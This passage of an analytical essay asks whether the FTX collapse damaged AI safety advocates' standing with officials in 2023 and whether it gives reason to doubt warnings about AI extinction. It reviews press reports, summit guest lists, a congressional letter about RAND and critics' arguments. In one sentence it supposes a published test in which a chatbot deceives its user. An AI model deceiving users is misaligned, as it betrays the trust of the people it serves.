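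Four days later, Lazzaro retold Politico's findings without mentioning FTX, Bankman-Fried or effective altruism. Lazzaro kept the accusation and arguably made it harsher, writing that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington" and comparing its efforts with the nearly $69 million that five large technology companies had spent on federal lobbying in 2022.

But the retelling left out effective altruism, which makes Open Philanthropy look like a front for companies that want favorable rules. Its staff had worried about AI catastrophe for years, and most of them probably meant it. Readers need to know about the movement, though not about FTX, to understand why a foundation would spend its money this way.

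The other stories depend on FTX to different degrees. Without it, the Byline Times investigation would lose the item about Ought and its moral argument, but keep Clifford's link to Hassabis and Open Philanthropy's links to Christiano and Krueger. Fast Company's essay would lose the redemption theory, its most original claim, leaving the complaint about marketing and distraction that several of the ten May reports had already included. McBain's essay would need a different subject.

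The deletion test applies only to what journalists published. FTX might have made an editor more willing to pay for a long investigation of effective altruist donors. That would be an association effect even if the finished article mentioned Bankman-Fried only once, and it would be hard to detect from outside the newsroom. But reporters also investigate networks of this kind without a scandal to prompt them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist and one of the main critics of Open Philanthropy in Bordelon's reporting, said it was following "the same playbook" as Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who had recently built a similar network in Washington.

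## Whether officials drew back

Press criticism can damage a movement's reputation, but officials decide whether to act on its warnings. Officials who lost trust in EA-linked groups after FTX could have ignored their emails, refused to meet them, canceled their appointments, avoided their language or returned money connected with them. Most of these reactions, other than ignoring emails, would have left some public trace.

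Members of Congress were probably much more likely than ordinary Americans to know about Bankman-Fried's connection to effective altruism. In December 2022 the Associated Press contacted more than four dozen current and incoming lawmakers who had taken campaign money from him, and its story described him as a proponent of effective altruism who had become a "pariah". So the polls showing that hardly anyone knew of the movement are a poor guide to opinion in Congress.

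### The cryptocurrency bill

Congress did draw back from the Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act, a bill to regulate cryptocurrency trading. Bankman-Fried had been one of its main advocates. After the bankruptcy, members of the Senate Agriculture Committee, which was handling the bill, stressed the need to re-examine all of it. Gary Gensler, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, called it "too light-touch". Fortune (2022) reported that the bill's association with Bankman-Fried had hurt its chances and that it had practically no hope of passing that year, though one person told the magazine that passage by then had always been unlikely.

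Officials were willing to distance themselves from Bankman-Fried publicly and explain why. If they had wanted to distance themselves from AI safety too, at least a few would probably have said so.

The cryptocurrency bill would have regulated Bankman-Fried's own business, and Stars and Stripes (2022) described him as selling Washington on rules that promised to work to his advantage. The AI proposals of 2023, by contrast, came from other people after he had lost all his influence. An official could easily have turned against the bill because of FTX without seeing any reason to think differently about AI.

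### Returned donations

Lawyers for the FTX estate estimated that the company and its staff had given $93 million in political donations, according to Schwartz (2023) in *FTX sends confidential letters to politicians, tells them to pay back $93M*. Hamilton, Ligon and Napolitano (2023) counted 196 members of the new Congress, more than one in three, who had taken direct contributions from FTX executives, in *Congress' FTX Problem*.

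Bankman-Fried gave directly to far fewer of them. Gizmodo, summarizing the same count, reported that he donated to 58 politicians, about one in nine members of Congress. Ryan Salame, another FTX executive, donated to 93, and Nishad Singh to 53. Direct gifts understate Bankman-Fried's reach, though, because he also funded outside political groups and claimed to have secretly given Republicans as much as he gave Democrats.

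By January 2023, 34 campaigns that had received FTX money had said they would donate it to nonprofits, and another 14 were holding it while they waited for instructions on returning it. This is good evidence that politicians didn't want to be associated with FTX's money, but it isn't much evidence of how they viewed warnings about AI.

Politicians also had legal reasons to give the money up. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) reported that Brett Kappel, a campaign finance lawyer who had worked for both parties, said it would be "prudent" to set the donations aside. In February 2023 the estate began writing to recipients to ask for the money back and reserved the right to sue them. A politician who didn't care about Bankman-Fried's reputation might still have returned a donation to avoid a legal fight.

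Beto O'Rourke, the Democratic candidate for governor of Texas, made one of the largest refunds, returning $1 million a week before FTX filed for bankruptcy, so the refund wasn't a reaction to the filing. A campaign spokesman said the donation was unsolicited and had surprised the campaign, according to The Texas Tribune's *Beto O’Rourke returned $1 million check from FTX’s Sam Bankman-Fried* (2022).

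The political spending most closely connected with effective altruism was about pandemics. Bankman-Fried and his brother Gabe set up a nonprofit, Guarding Against Pandemics, and a political committee, Protect Our Future, which officially promoted candidates who cared about preventing pandemics and received $27 million from Bankman-Fried. According to Time, the brothers also wanted to bring "crypto-friendly faces" to Congress, and Ellison recalled that Bankman-Fried thought fairly small sums could buy a lot of influence.

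This gave congressional staff reasonable grounds for suspicion. A staffer who had met the brothers' pandemic lobbyists in 2022, and later learned where the money came from, might well have been wary of the next well-funded group to warn of a global catastrophe. But it's hard to find an official who publicly cited this as a reason to distrust warnings about AI.

### The official record in 2023

Officials made several important decisions and statements about AI in 2023 that involved people or groups with ties to effective altruism or FTX.

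| Date in 2023 | Decision or statement | Tie to effective altruism or FTX |
|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, meets three AI company heads | FTX had invested in one of the companies, Anthropic |
| 7 September | Britain's AI taskforce announces advisers and partners | Two partners had ties to FTX money, and others to Open Philanthropy |
| 13 September | Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quotes the May statement | The Center for AI Safety had organized it |
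| 26 October | Sunak quotes the May statement | The same |
| 30 October | President Biden signs an executive order on AI | RAND, which had Open Philanthropy money, reportedly advised on it |
| 1–2 November | Governments meet at Bletchley Park | At least seven nonprofit guests had ties to effective altruism |
| 14 December | Members of Congress write to a science agency about AI safety research | RAND was reportedly in line for a grant |

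None of these officials seems to have mentioned FTX in these documents and speeches. That alone is weak evidence that they did not draw back, since governments rarely say publicly whom they decided not to invite. The people they did invite, and what officials already knew about those people, are more useful evidence.

### Britain

On 24 May 2023, Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". Sunak's government was therefore willing to use such language six days before the Center for AI Safety released its statement. Anthropic had announced in April 2022 that Bankman-Fried led one of its funding rounds, so by then its tie to FTX had been public for more than a year.

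The taskforce is a better test of whether officials drew back, because it chose both nonprofits and companies as partners. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced that Paul Christiano would join its advisory board. Its partners included the Center for AI Safety and ARC Evals, the part of Christiano's Alignment Research Center that had tested GPT-4. It also planned to work with RAND and with Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit funded by Open Philanthropy.

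The Alignment Research Center had announced its FTX grant in 2022, so the government could have found out about it with a quick search. The government still appointed Christiano, which is decent evidence that a publicly known FTX grant didn't disqualify a group, at least if the group had promised to return the money.

The taskforce also wanted Dan Hendrycks and his staff at the Center for AI Safety to help it deal with the wider scientific community before the summit. That would be a strange job to give a group that officials thought had a bad reputation. But they may not have known about the center's $6.5 million from FTX, which became public only on 25 October.

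The next day Sunak quoted the Center's statement on extinction in a speech about AI at the Royal Society. He credited it to "hundreds of the world's leading AI experts" and didn't name the Center (Sunak, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). The Center was still on the guest list for Bletchley Park when the government updated it on 31 October (UK government, *AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

This shows that the news about the Center's funding didn't cause an immediate break. It doesn't show much more, because Sunak had probably settled on most of his speech before the news came out, and withdrawing an invitation a few days before a summit would have attracted far more attention than letting it stand.

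The guest list included 46 academic and civil society organizations. At least seven had ties to effective altruism through funding, staff or ideas: Open Philanthropy, the Center for AI Safety, the Alignment Research Center, the Future of Life Institute, RAND, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Open Philanthropy stands out because it was the movement's main funder and had little technical expertise. The government also invited the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which concentrate on harms that AI already causes, so it was not listening only to people worried about extinction.

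These relationships continued after the first announcement. On 30 October Hogarth (2023), who chaired the taskforce, reported that it now had 11 partner organizations and had tripled its research capacity. The taskforce then became the AI Safety Institute. By its third progress report, the institute had begun testing advanced AI systems before their release.

### The missing word "extinction"

In the joint *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, the governments at Bletchley Park warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and of problems controlling AI systems so that they do what people intend, but they didn't use the word "extinction". On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* noticed that this stopped short of warning that AI might take over or kill everyone, though he thought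 the wording was slightly better than he had expected.

Officials may have left the word "extinction" out of the Bletchley Declaration to keep their distance from effective altruism, but the need for agreement could also explain the omission. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union, including China and the United States, had to agree on the text, and texts that many governments must approve usually end up milder than their keenest supporters would like. Sunak, who hosted the summit, had quoted the word a week earlier. The declaration also kept the idea of losing control of AI, which was more distinctive of AI safety researchers than "extinction" was.

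Von der Leyen had quoted the same statement on 13 September, in her annual speech to the European Parliament, crediting it to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts" (von der Leyen, 2023), again without naming the Center. She spoke six weeks before the Center's FTX money became public, so she can hardly have omitted its name because of that money, and Sunak introduced the statement in nearly the same way. Both probably credited the signatories because an audience would find them more impressive than an unfamiliar nonprofit.

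Von der Leyen made limited use of the warning. She called for a global expert panel on AI and urged the Parliament to adopt the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021, before the scandal and the warnings. Her speech is good evidence that the warning was respectable enough to use in a major political speech, but weaker evidence that it changed policy.

### Washington before the letter

In the United States, Congress kept inviting people with similar ties. On 25 July a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard testimony from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, alongside Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who worries about losing control of AI. In the autumn Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, held a series of private forums on AI with three other senators. Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* reported that those three senators' offices all had staff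 funded by Open Philanthropy.

One of the last forums was about "doomsday scenarios". It took place on 6 December, a month after Bankman-Fried's conviction. Its guests included Malo Bourgon, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that had spent two decades warning about superintelligent AI and had received money from Open Philanthropy. Reporters weren't allowed into the forums, so senators may have asked guests about FTX without the public learning of it. But the invitations show that Schumer's group did not treat doomsday scenarios as too embarrassing to discuss.

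Biden's executive order also took up some of the AI safety movement's concerns. It required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the government about their safety tests, and it listed escape from human control among the dangers such models might pose. It did not mention extinction. Much of the order was about other matters, such as fraud, privacy, discrimination and jobs.

DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) reported that RAND played an important advisory role in shaping the order. It's unclear how much of the text came from RAND, and other advisers may have wanted the same things. If the report is right, though, a group with a large grant from Open Philanthropy had real influence on American AI policy within a year of the FTX bankruptcy.

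### The letter about RAND

Six members of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on 14 December. NIST was setting up the US AI Safety Institute and planned to pay outside groups for research. The signers included the committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, according to *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from Rep. Valerie Foushee's office.

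The letter didn't name the groups that might receive money. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* reported that RAND was one of them, attributing this to an AI researcher and a policy specialist at a large technology company. In a footnote, the lawmakers cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as a worrying example of research that hadn't gone through academic peer review.

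The letter doesn't appear to mention FTX or effective altruism. The lawmakers complained about the scientific quality of AI safety research, and the complaint was at least partly fair, because researchers in the field often publish their work online without waiting for outside review. Data & Society, a research institute that studies how technology affects people, cited the letter in its *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024) to argue that the field's methods were contested and lacked scientific validity.

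The lawmakers may have disliked effective altruism and complained about peer review because that seemed more polite. By December the press had tied RAND to the movement, and OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman only four weeks earlier. But RAND isn't known to have taken FTX money, so even then they would have been objecting to the movement in general, and the trouble at OpenAI would explain that at least as well as FTX.

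The same lawmakers' other decisions also suggest that they meant what they wrote. Their committee had called RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, as a witness in June 2023 (House Science Committee hearing record, 2023). Ten weeks after the letter, three of its six signers asked for an additional $10 million for the AI Safety Institute (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024). They wanted NIST to be more careful about whom it paid, but they also wanted the institute to have more money.

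### "Unusually spooked"

The main evidence that FTX did more damage in policy circles is secondhand. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, the Centre for Effective Altruism's June 2023 summary of the polling, mentioned claims that people working in policy had been "unusually spooked" by FTX.

The people who were spooked may have been officials outside the movement, which would be evidence that advocates lost standing. They may instead have been effective altruists with policy jobs, who feared losing standing and could have been wrong. Ben West's suspicion that effective altruists in policy overestimated outsiders' interest fits the second reading better. The summary called the claim plausible but gave no example of a canceled meeting or an unanswered request.

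No policy staffer seems to have published a first-hand account of an official turning someone away because of FTX. If it did happen, staffers might well have kept quiet, because they depend on good relations with officials and a public complaint could damage those relations. The rumors deserve some weight for that reason, and because people inside a legislature or a government department often notice a change in mood long before it appears in any document.

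AI safety advocates could also have hurt their own efforts out of fear, even if officials never drew back. An advocate who was worried about FTX might have asked for fewer meetings, or left a fellowship with an effective altruist group off her résumé. Meetings she didn't request would leave no refusals in the public record, so it would look the same as if she had never been interested.

People did avoid the effective altruist label, but not only because of FTX. One reader of the essay *EA Adjacency as FTX Trauma* compared the label to supporting a baseball team. Listeners discount a Yankees fan's prediction that the Yankees will win the World Series more than they would the same prediction from someone who just follows baseball. *The Soul of EA is in Trouble* gives another reason, which is that people working on AI now want much broader political alliances than a small philosophical movement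 could support. Both reasons apply especially to policy, where advocates need the votes of people who may find the movement's ideas strange.

### Why access doesn't prove there was no harm

FTX could have done harm with officials despite all these invitations. Suppose a safety researcher met five officials in 2022. In 2023 ChatGPT makes AI an urgent subject, and 20 officials would like to see her, but a quarter decide against it because of FTX. She meets 15, three times as many as the year before, so she would probably think the scandal hadn't affected her, even though she would have met all 20 without it.

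Demand for advice rose very quickly in 2023. When Hogarth arrived at the British government's technology department in June, it employed only one researcher who specialized in the most advanced AI, with three years of experience. Within months the department had to recruit a research team and prepare a summit for dozens of countries. Hardly anyone outside the AI companies had experience testing advanced models for dangerous abilities, and many of those who did had worked at EA-linked groups. Officials who disliked a group's connection with FTX may have hired its people anyway for lack of alternatives.

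Anthropic's access to the British government is even weaker evidence about reputation. The government wanted to examine the leading companies' models and needed the companies' cooperation to do so. It would have had good reason to meet Anthropic's chief executive even if ministers had thought very badly of the company's early investors.

The best way around this problem would be to compare groups with FTX ties to similar groups without them. The Alignment Research Center, which had taken FTX money, received an invitation to the Bletchley Park summit, and so did the Future of Life Institute, which apparently hadn't. That's mildly reassuring for the groups with ties, but an invitation doesn't show whether officials took one guest's advice more seriously than another's. At the summit the British government announced that Bengio, who had no known FTX tie, would lead an international scientific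 report on AI, but he was one of the most famous AI researchers in the world and would have been an obvious choice anyway.

Scientists and company leaders also gave officials a reason to take the warning seriously without trusting effective altruists. Sunak said in his speech that leaders had a responsibility to act when so many of AI's biggest developers were themselves warning of these risks. A minister could accept that argument while thinking the Center for AI Safety was disreputable. So even if the FTX collapse lowered the standing of EA-linked groups with officials, it may have hurt the credibility of the warnings much less.

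The officials' record rules out a general boycott, but not a modest loss, such as a few missed meetings or a memo that a senator's aide would otherwise have read. Official records are unlikely to show losses that small. British ministers, for example, publish lists of the outside groups they meet, but not of the requests they turn down.

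## Does the FTX scandal give a reason to doubt the warnings?

An official who stopped reading a safety group's memos because of FTX may have been unfair to the group or may have been right to trust it less, depending on whether the scandal was evidence that the group was wrong about AI.

The FTX scandal is no reason to doubt arguments that people can check for themselves. If a researcher publishes a test in which a chatbot deceives its user, others can repeat the test, and it doesn't matter who paid for it. But hardly anyone can work out alone how likely AI is to cause extinction, so most people rely partly on the word of those who have studied the question, and a scandal can be a good reason to give someone's word less weight. The one-sentence statement of May 2023 gave readers only the word of its signatories.

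Critics have drawn four arguments from FTX. They concern the judgment of the people giving the warnings, how they reason, their donors' interests, and their association with a criminal. Only the argument from association is a fallacy, though FTX adds less to the other three than it might seem.

### Judgment

The economist Tyler Cowen made the argument about judgment within weeks of the collapse, in Marginal Revolution's *A simple point about existential risk* (2022). "Hardly anyone associated with Future Fund saw the existential risk to…Future Fund", he wrote, so he doubted that they could predict threats to humanity's survival. His argument has three premises:

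1. People at the Future Fund and around it didn't see the danger that was about to destroy it.
2. The danger from AI is much more complex and further away.
3. People who miss a danger right beside them are unlikely to be good at judging a more complex and distant one.

The third premise is the weakest. Spotting a fraud and forecasting a technology take different skills and information, so people who missed the fraud can still be right about AI. Bankman-Fried hid what Alameda had taken, whereas the arguments about AI are public. Many of FTX's investors also missed the fraud, as Carmichael (2023) notes in *Questioning the analytical methods of Effective Altruism*. Since nearly everyone missed it, missing it is weak evidence about any one person's judgment.

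But the movement's leaders had more information than the investors did. According to Carmichael, several people had warned them, beginning in 2018, that Bankman-Fried was "unethical, duplicitous, and negligent". 80,000 Hours still featured him on its podcast as a positive example of an ambitious career, and withdrew the endorsement only on 17 November 2022, six days after the bankruptcy. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Émile Torres (2026), a former insider who became one of the movement's fiercest critics, accuses MacAskill and others of knowingly spreading the story that Bankman-Fried lived modestly, when he had a $35 million penthouse.

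Even if nobody lied, effective altruists' trust in Sam Bankman-Fried looks more like ignoring complaints about a generous friend than being fooled by false accounts. That failure matters in AI policy, where people often have to decide whether to trust the head of a company. After FTX, it was reasonable to be wary when effective altruists vouched for an AI company or its chief executive.

It was much less reasonable to become more relaxed about AI itself. Effective altruists failed to see a catastrophe coming at FTX, and if they were making the same mistake about AI, they would be underestimating the danger.

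The practical lessons people drew from FTX also had little to do with AI. Scott Alexander, a blogger in the movement, listed some of them in an essay that bern (2024) excerpted in *Against Learning From Dramatic Events*. They included calling out a deceptive chief executive quickly, even without proof, and making sure that companies have strong boards, which would be equally good advice if AI were harmless.

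A record of past predictions about AI and similar dangers would be better evidence of effective altruists' judgment than the FTX scandal. Carmichael reports the defense that effective altruists worried about pandemics and AI when most people knew of them only from films, and that these concerns later looked prescient. These two successes are more relevant to the AI warnings than a donor's accounting, but they are too few to count as a track record, since people who worry about many things will be right about some of them.

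Cowen also drew the lesson that many of the real threats to humanity come from hubris and human frailty, and he generally preferred investing in talent and good institutions to fine-tuning predictions. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) assess the stronger claim that reducing ordinary human failings would make it unnecessary to spend much on studying an AI takeover. They agree that reducing these failings would prevent many serious harms. But somebody has to study the possible disasters to find out which failings matter most, and there is no obvious reason not to do both.

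They also point out that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who both helped to invent modern AI, disagree so much about the danger that some leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. Evidently, people who did not know Bankman-Fried can also have bad judgment about AI.

### Reasoning

In a January 2022 interview for Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), Cowen offered Bankman-Fried an imaginary bet with a 51% chance of gaining a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything would disappear. Bankman-Fried had some caveats, such as whether a second Earth would really double the value of the first, but he defended taking the bet repeatedly. When Cowen suggested that this would end in nonexistence, Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence" (reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Be careful what you announce about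 your expected value maximization*, 2024).

The expected value of a bet is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Each round of Cowen's game turns one Earth into 1.02 Earths on average (0.51 × 2), so by this measure it is always worth playing again. After ten rounds the average is 1.22 Earths, but the chance that anything is left is 0.51¹⁰, or about one in 840.

Critics argue that expected-value reasoning helped to ruin FTX and also led to the alarm about AI. Their argument works only if Bankman-Fried pursued expected value with little regard for ruin, if this habit contributed to the fraud, and if the people who warn about AI reached their conclusion the same way, by multiplying a tiny chance of saving humanity by an immense number of future lives.

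There is good evidence that Bankman-Fried thought like this. Carmichael quotes him as saying that the best strategy "is one that probably fails". It is harder to show that this thinking caused the fraud. A journalist had partly blamed the dominance of philosophy in the movement. In *Reflections on Vox's "How effective altruism let SBF happen"*, the philosopher Richard Chappell replied that "there is no philosophical view on which he made wise decisions", and blamed immaturity and a lack of respect for the ordinary safeguards of good governance.

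Chappell is probably right that no sensible theory recommends stealing from customers. But a theory can be dangerous when someone applies it badly, especially if it encourages him to bet everything on his own estimates. Some leading effective altruists had the same worry. Carmichael reports that Holden Karnofsky, the former head of Open Philanthropy, thought it was a bad idea to embrace the movement's core ideas "without limits or reservations".

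Estimates about the far future are especially easy to get wrong. One critic whom Carmichael quotes imagines giving $1,000 to a group that studies AI risk, and assumes that 10⁵² future lives are at stake. The gift saves 10³⁵ lives on average if it cuts the chance of extinction by one part in 10¹⁷, but practically none if it cuts the chance by one part in 10⁶⁵. Nobody can tell which figure is closer to the truth, so the calculation can't show whether the gift is a good one.

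This is a serious objection to some longtermist arguments, but it also assumes, less plausibly, that the warnings about AI depend on such arguments.

### Does the extinction argument need longtermism?

*Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work* presents a case for reducing extinction risk that gives no weight to the distant future. Shulman, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, starts from the amount American government agencies will pay to save one American's life, which is up to about $4 million. By that standard, saving all of the roughly 330 million Americans would be worth about $1,300 trillion. Cutting the chance of their deaths by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $1.3 trillion, vastly more than anyone spends on AI safety.

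Shulman's case depends on the risk being fairly high and on money being able to reduce it. Longtermism is necessary only when the probability is tiny. If AI had a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing all eight billion people alive today, the expected number of deaths would be 0.008, and only an enormous number of future people could make reducing the risk a priority.

Most people who warn about AI think the risk is much higher than that. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control at 10% or more. Someone who believes that has reason to be alarmed even without counting future generations.

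Critics can reply that the 10% is also made up. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, whom Carmichael also quotes, argues that the most anyone can say about such distant risks is that they are extremely likely, possible or impossible to rule out. This criticism is fair, and researchers who choose 10% may well mean little more than "possible". But the criticism doesn't depend on FTX, and even a possibility that everyone will die is worrying.

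Another, more basic problem with the comparison is that Bankman-Fried was willing to accept a 49% chance of losing everything for a large gain, while the people behind the warnings wanted to give up or at least delay some of AI's benefits to lower the chance of disaster. Someone who reasoned about AI as he did might want to build it as fast as possible, because the benefits could be enormous. Both ways of thinking involve probabilities, but the ruin of someone who took large risks isn't a reason to reject an attempt to reduce risk.

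Longtermism matters more when people rank dangers. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (Radical Philosophy, 2023), the philosopher Alice Crary objects that Ord and MacAskill treat climate change as less urgent than AI because it is less likely to kill everyone. A reader could accept her criticism, spend more on climate change, and still think that AI might cause extinction.

### Interest

The argument about donors' interests is the most important of the four, because it could apply to the whole field, not just people who knew Bankman-Fried. Its best-known advocate is Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher whose work David Sacks later used against AI safety groups. Weiss-Blatt calculated in Techdirt's *2023: The Year of AI Panic* that effective altruist organizations had put half a billion dollars into work on extinction risks from AI since 2014. None of it went to nearer concerns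 such as privacy, fairness or jobs. Gebru had already argued in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022) that the movement's ideology was driving the AI research agenda.

Set out in full, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A few donors who already feared extinction paid for most of the research on it.
2. Researchers tend to study what donors will pay for, and people who disagree with a donor tend to work elsewhere.
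3. The published research therefore makes extinction look more likely than it would if the money had come from people with a wider range of opinions.

The field could be biased even if all its researchers and donors were sincere.

FTX plays only a small part in the argument. The Future Fund gave AI safety between $32 million and $40 million, which is 6% to 8% of half a billion. Weiss-Blatt named Open Philanthropy as the main source and mentioned FTX only among the others. She even wrote that Open Philanthropy had supplied over 90% of the Center for AI Safety's funds, which can't be right if one counts the $6.5 million from FTX. A critic trying to discredit the Center could have emphasized FTX much more than she did.

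FTX's investment in Anthropic better fits Gebru's complaint that the movement was creating a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety. FTX put about $500 million into Anthropic, more than ten times what it gave to AI safety groups, so most of its AI money went into building the technology rather than warning about it. Anthropic's founders would say that building AI carefully is part of making it safe. But someone who thinks the race is the main danger has a reason to object to that investment, whether or not the money was honestly obtained.

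The second premise needs the most support. Donors may have changed what researchers believed, or they may have funded people who already believed it. One test is whether people these donors didn't pay were also worried.

Alexander argues against the theory that AI companies invented the danger to raise their share prices. He cites the survey of researchers, the warnings from Hinton and Bengio, and people who made considerable sacrifices to leave AI companies. For example, when Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

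These examples are strong evidence against the theory about share prices, but weaker evidence against Weiss-Blatt's argument about charitable donors, because someone can be independent of AI companies without being independent of effective altruism. Alexander also cites Paul Christiano, whose research center received an FTX grant. The survey is better evidence because most of the researchers presumably had no connection with the movement, although worried researchers may have been more likely to respond.

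Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for the related complaint that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI is already causing. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rush of investment than talk of extinction. President Biden's executive order also dealt with current harms, and California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks. Funding for AI ethics groups continued, and public interest in the subject grew or held steady.

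They accept that there could be some trade-offs, since someone mainly worried about biased systems might spend the same safety budget differently from someone mainly worried about uncontrollable ones. But their evidence is mostly about politics and public attention, and it doesn't show what researchers would have studied if the half a billion dollars had come from somebody else.

One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter, so a strict critic could raise the argument about interests against this paper too. But the paper sets out its premises and evidence for anyone to check, so its authors' employers matter much less than they would if readers had to take its conclusions on trust.

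### Did the warnings change when the money stopped?

Alarm about AI grew after FTX collapsed in November 2022, when it should have faded if FTX's money had been producing it. Charitable funding for AI safety fell by about a third in 2023, the year the two famous warnings appeared. The Alignment Research Center tested GPT-4 after promising to return its FTX grant.

This is only moderate evidence against the argument about interests, for two reasons. ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave everyone something new to worry about at the same time. Open Philanthropy was also still paying for this work, so an organization that hoped for its grants had no financial reason to change its mind. A better test would be a year in which every donor with these views stopped giving, which hasn't happened.

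The earlier record is more useful because some of the warnings predate FTX's Future Fund. Alexander points out that Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was discussing the danger from superintelligent AI in a debate in October 2013, six years before FTX was founded. Amodei didn't work in the technology industry at the time. Ord published his estimate of a one in ten chance of disaster from AI in 2020, two years before the Future Fund opened.

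Weiss-Blatt herself supplied some of the best evidence that the fear of AI came before FTX's money. Her Techdirt article *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* collects messages in which effective altruists discussed whether to recruit people with appeals about global poverty and introduce them to AI risk later. In 2012 MacAskill wrote that, for anyone who took the arguments about existential risk seriously, alleviating poverty was "dwarfed" by reducing that risk. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said the rest of the movement mattered only if it brought people to "the actual plot".

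Weiss-Blatt concludes that the founders planned from the start to mislead donors and new members. The messages do show that some influential people thought AI was a bad public face for the movement, and a donor who gave to fight malaria could reasonably feel misled. But other effective altruists in the same collection criticized this approach, which makes a single plan less likely. And if Weiss-Blatt is right that AI was always the real priority, then FTX's money can't have created that priority in 2022.

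Many advocates stopped using the movement's name, probably partly to rebrand after the scandal, but their claims about the danger from AI don't seem to have changed.

### Association

Sam Bankman-Fried thought AI might kill everyone, and he gave money to people who warned about it. According to the argument from association, the warning is false because he was a criminal.

The FTX scandal would give a reason to doubt the warnings only if everything that criminals believe or pay for were false. Bankman-Fried also paid for work on preventing pandemics, and pandemics are real. His conviction showed that he had lied to customers about their deposits, but the jury heard no evidence about whether people can control advanced AI.

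A fact about someone is a reason to doubt their warning if it would make them more likely to give it even if the warning were false. Poor judgment, a habit of multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous numbers, and a salary that depends on alarming people would all do this, so arguments that point to them are legitimate, even where their premises are shaky. A donor's later conviction for fraud does not have this effect by itself.

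*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports a similar reply from some researchers inside and outside AI alignment, who argue that trying to prevent a catastrophe can be worthwhile whatever one thinks of the other opinions of people who helped develop the idea.

Few serious critics commit the fallacy openly. Torres comes close by claiming that effective altruism "produced Sam Bankman-Fried", but the argument that follows is about ethics. Earning to give could include working for what MacAskill called "immoral organizations", and Torres thinks this taught Bankman-Fried to ignore his moral integrity. That may be a good reason to distrust the movement's moral advice, and the argument would be fallacious only if someone concluded from it that AI is safe.

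Most of these critics had also made up their minds well before the bankruptcy. Torres turned against effective altruism around 2019 and published an essay against longtermism in October 2021. Crary published her first critique of effective altruism in 2021, and in her later essay dismissed the suspected fraud as "a sideshow to the main event". Gebru mentioned FTX to say that journalists were paying too little attention to the movement's influence on AI research. At an event recorded in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, she said she had mainly been interested in the connection between eugenics and the effort to build AI as capable as people.

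Critics who distrusted effective altruism before FTX collapsed are mostly using the scandal rhetorically when they cite it against the warnings. That isn't unfair, because people who already distrusted a movement can still point to new evidence against it. But their opposition doesn't show that FTX changed anyone's mind, and a reader who finds their older arguments unconvincing shouldn't be much more convinced now.

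### How much should a reader discount the warnings?

A likelihood ratio is the probability of a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. If people like a given speaker are four times as likely to give a warning when there is a real danger as when there isn't, that speaker's warning has a ratio of 4.

Suppose a reader thinks a claim about AI has a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. A speaker then says it is true, and this speaker is four times as likely to say so if the claim is true as if it is false (a ratio of 4). Multiplying the odds by 4 gives 4 to 4, or a 50% chance.

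Now suppose the reader learns that FTX funded the speaker and halves the ratio to 2. The odds become 2 to 4, so the claim's probability falls by 17 percentage points to 33%, which is a large drop.

An independent expert with a likelihood ratio of 4 then supports the claim too. The odds rise from 4:4 to 16:4 (80%) without the FTX discount, and from 2:4 to 8:4 (67%) with it, so the gap shrinks from 17 percentage points to 13.

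| What the reader has heard | Without the FTX discount | With the FTX discount |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 20% |
| The first speaker | 50% | 33% |
| The first speaker and an independent expert | 80% | 67% |
| The first speaker and an expert who partly relies on that speaker (ratio of 2) | 67% | 50% |
| The first speaker and an expert who only repeats that speaker | 50% | 33% |

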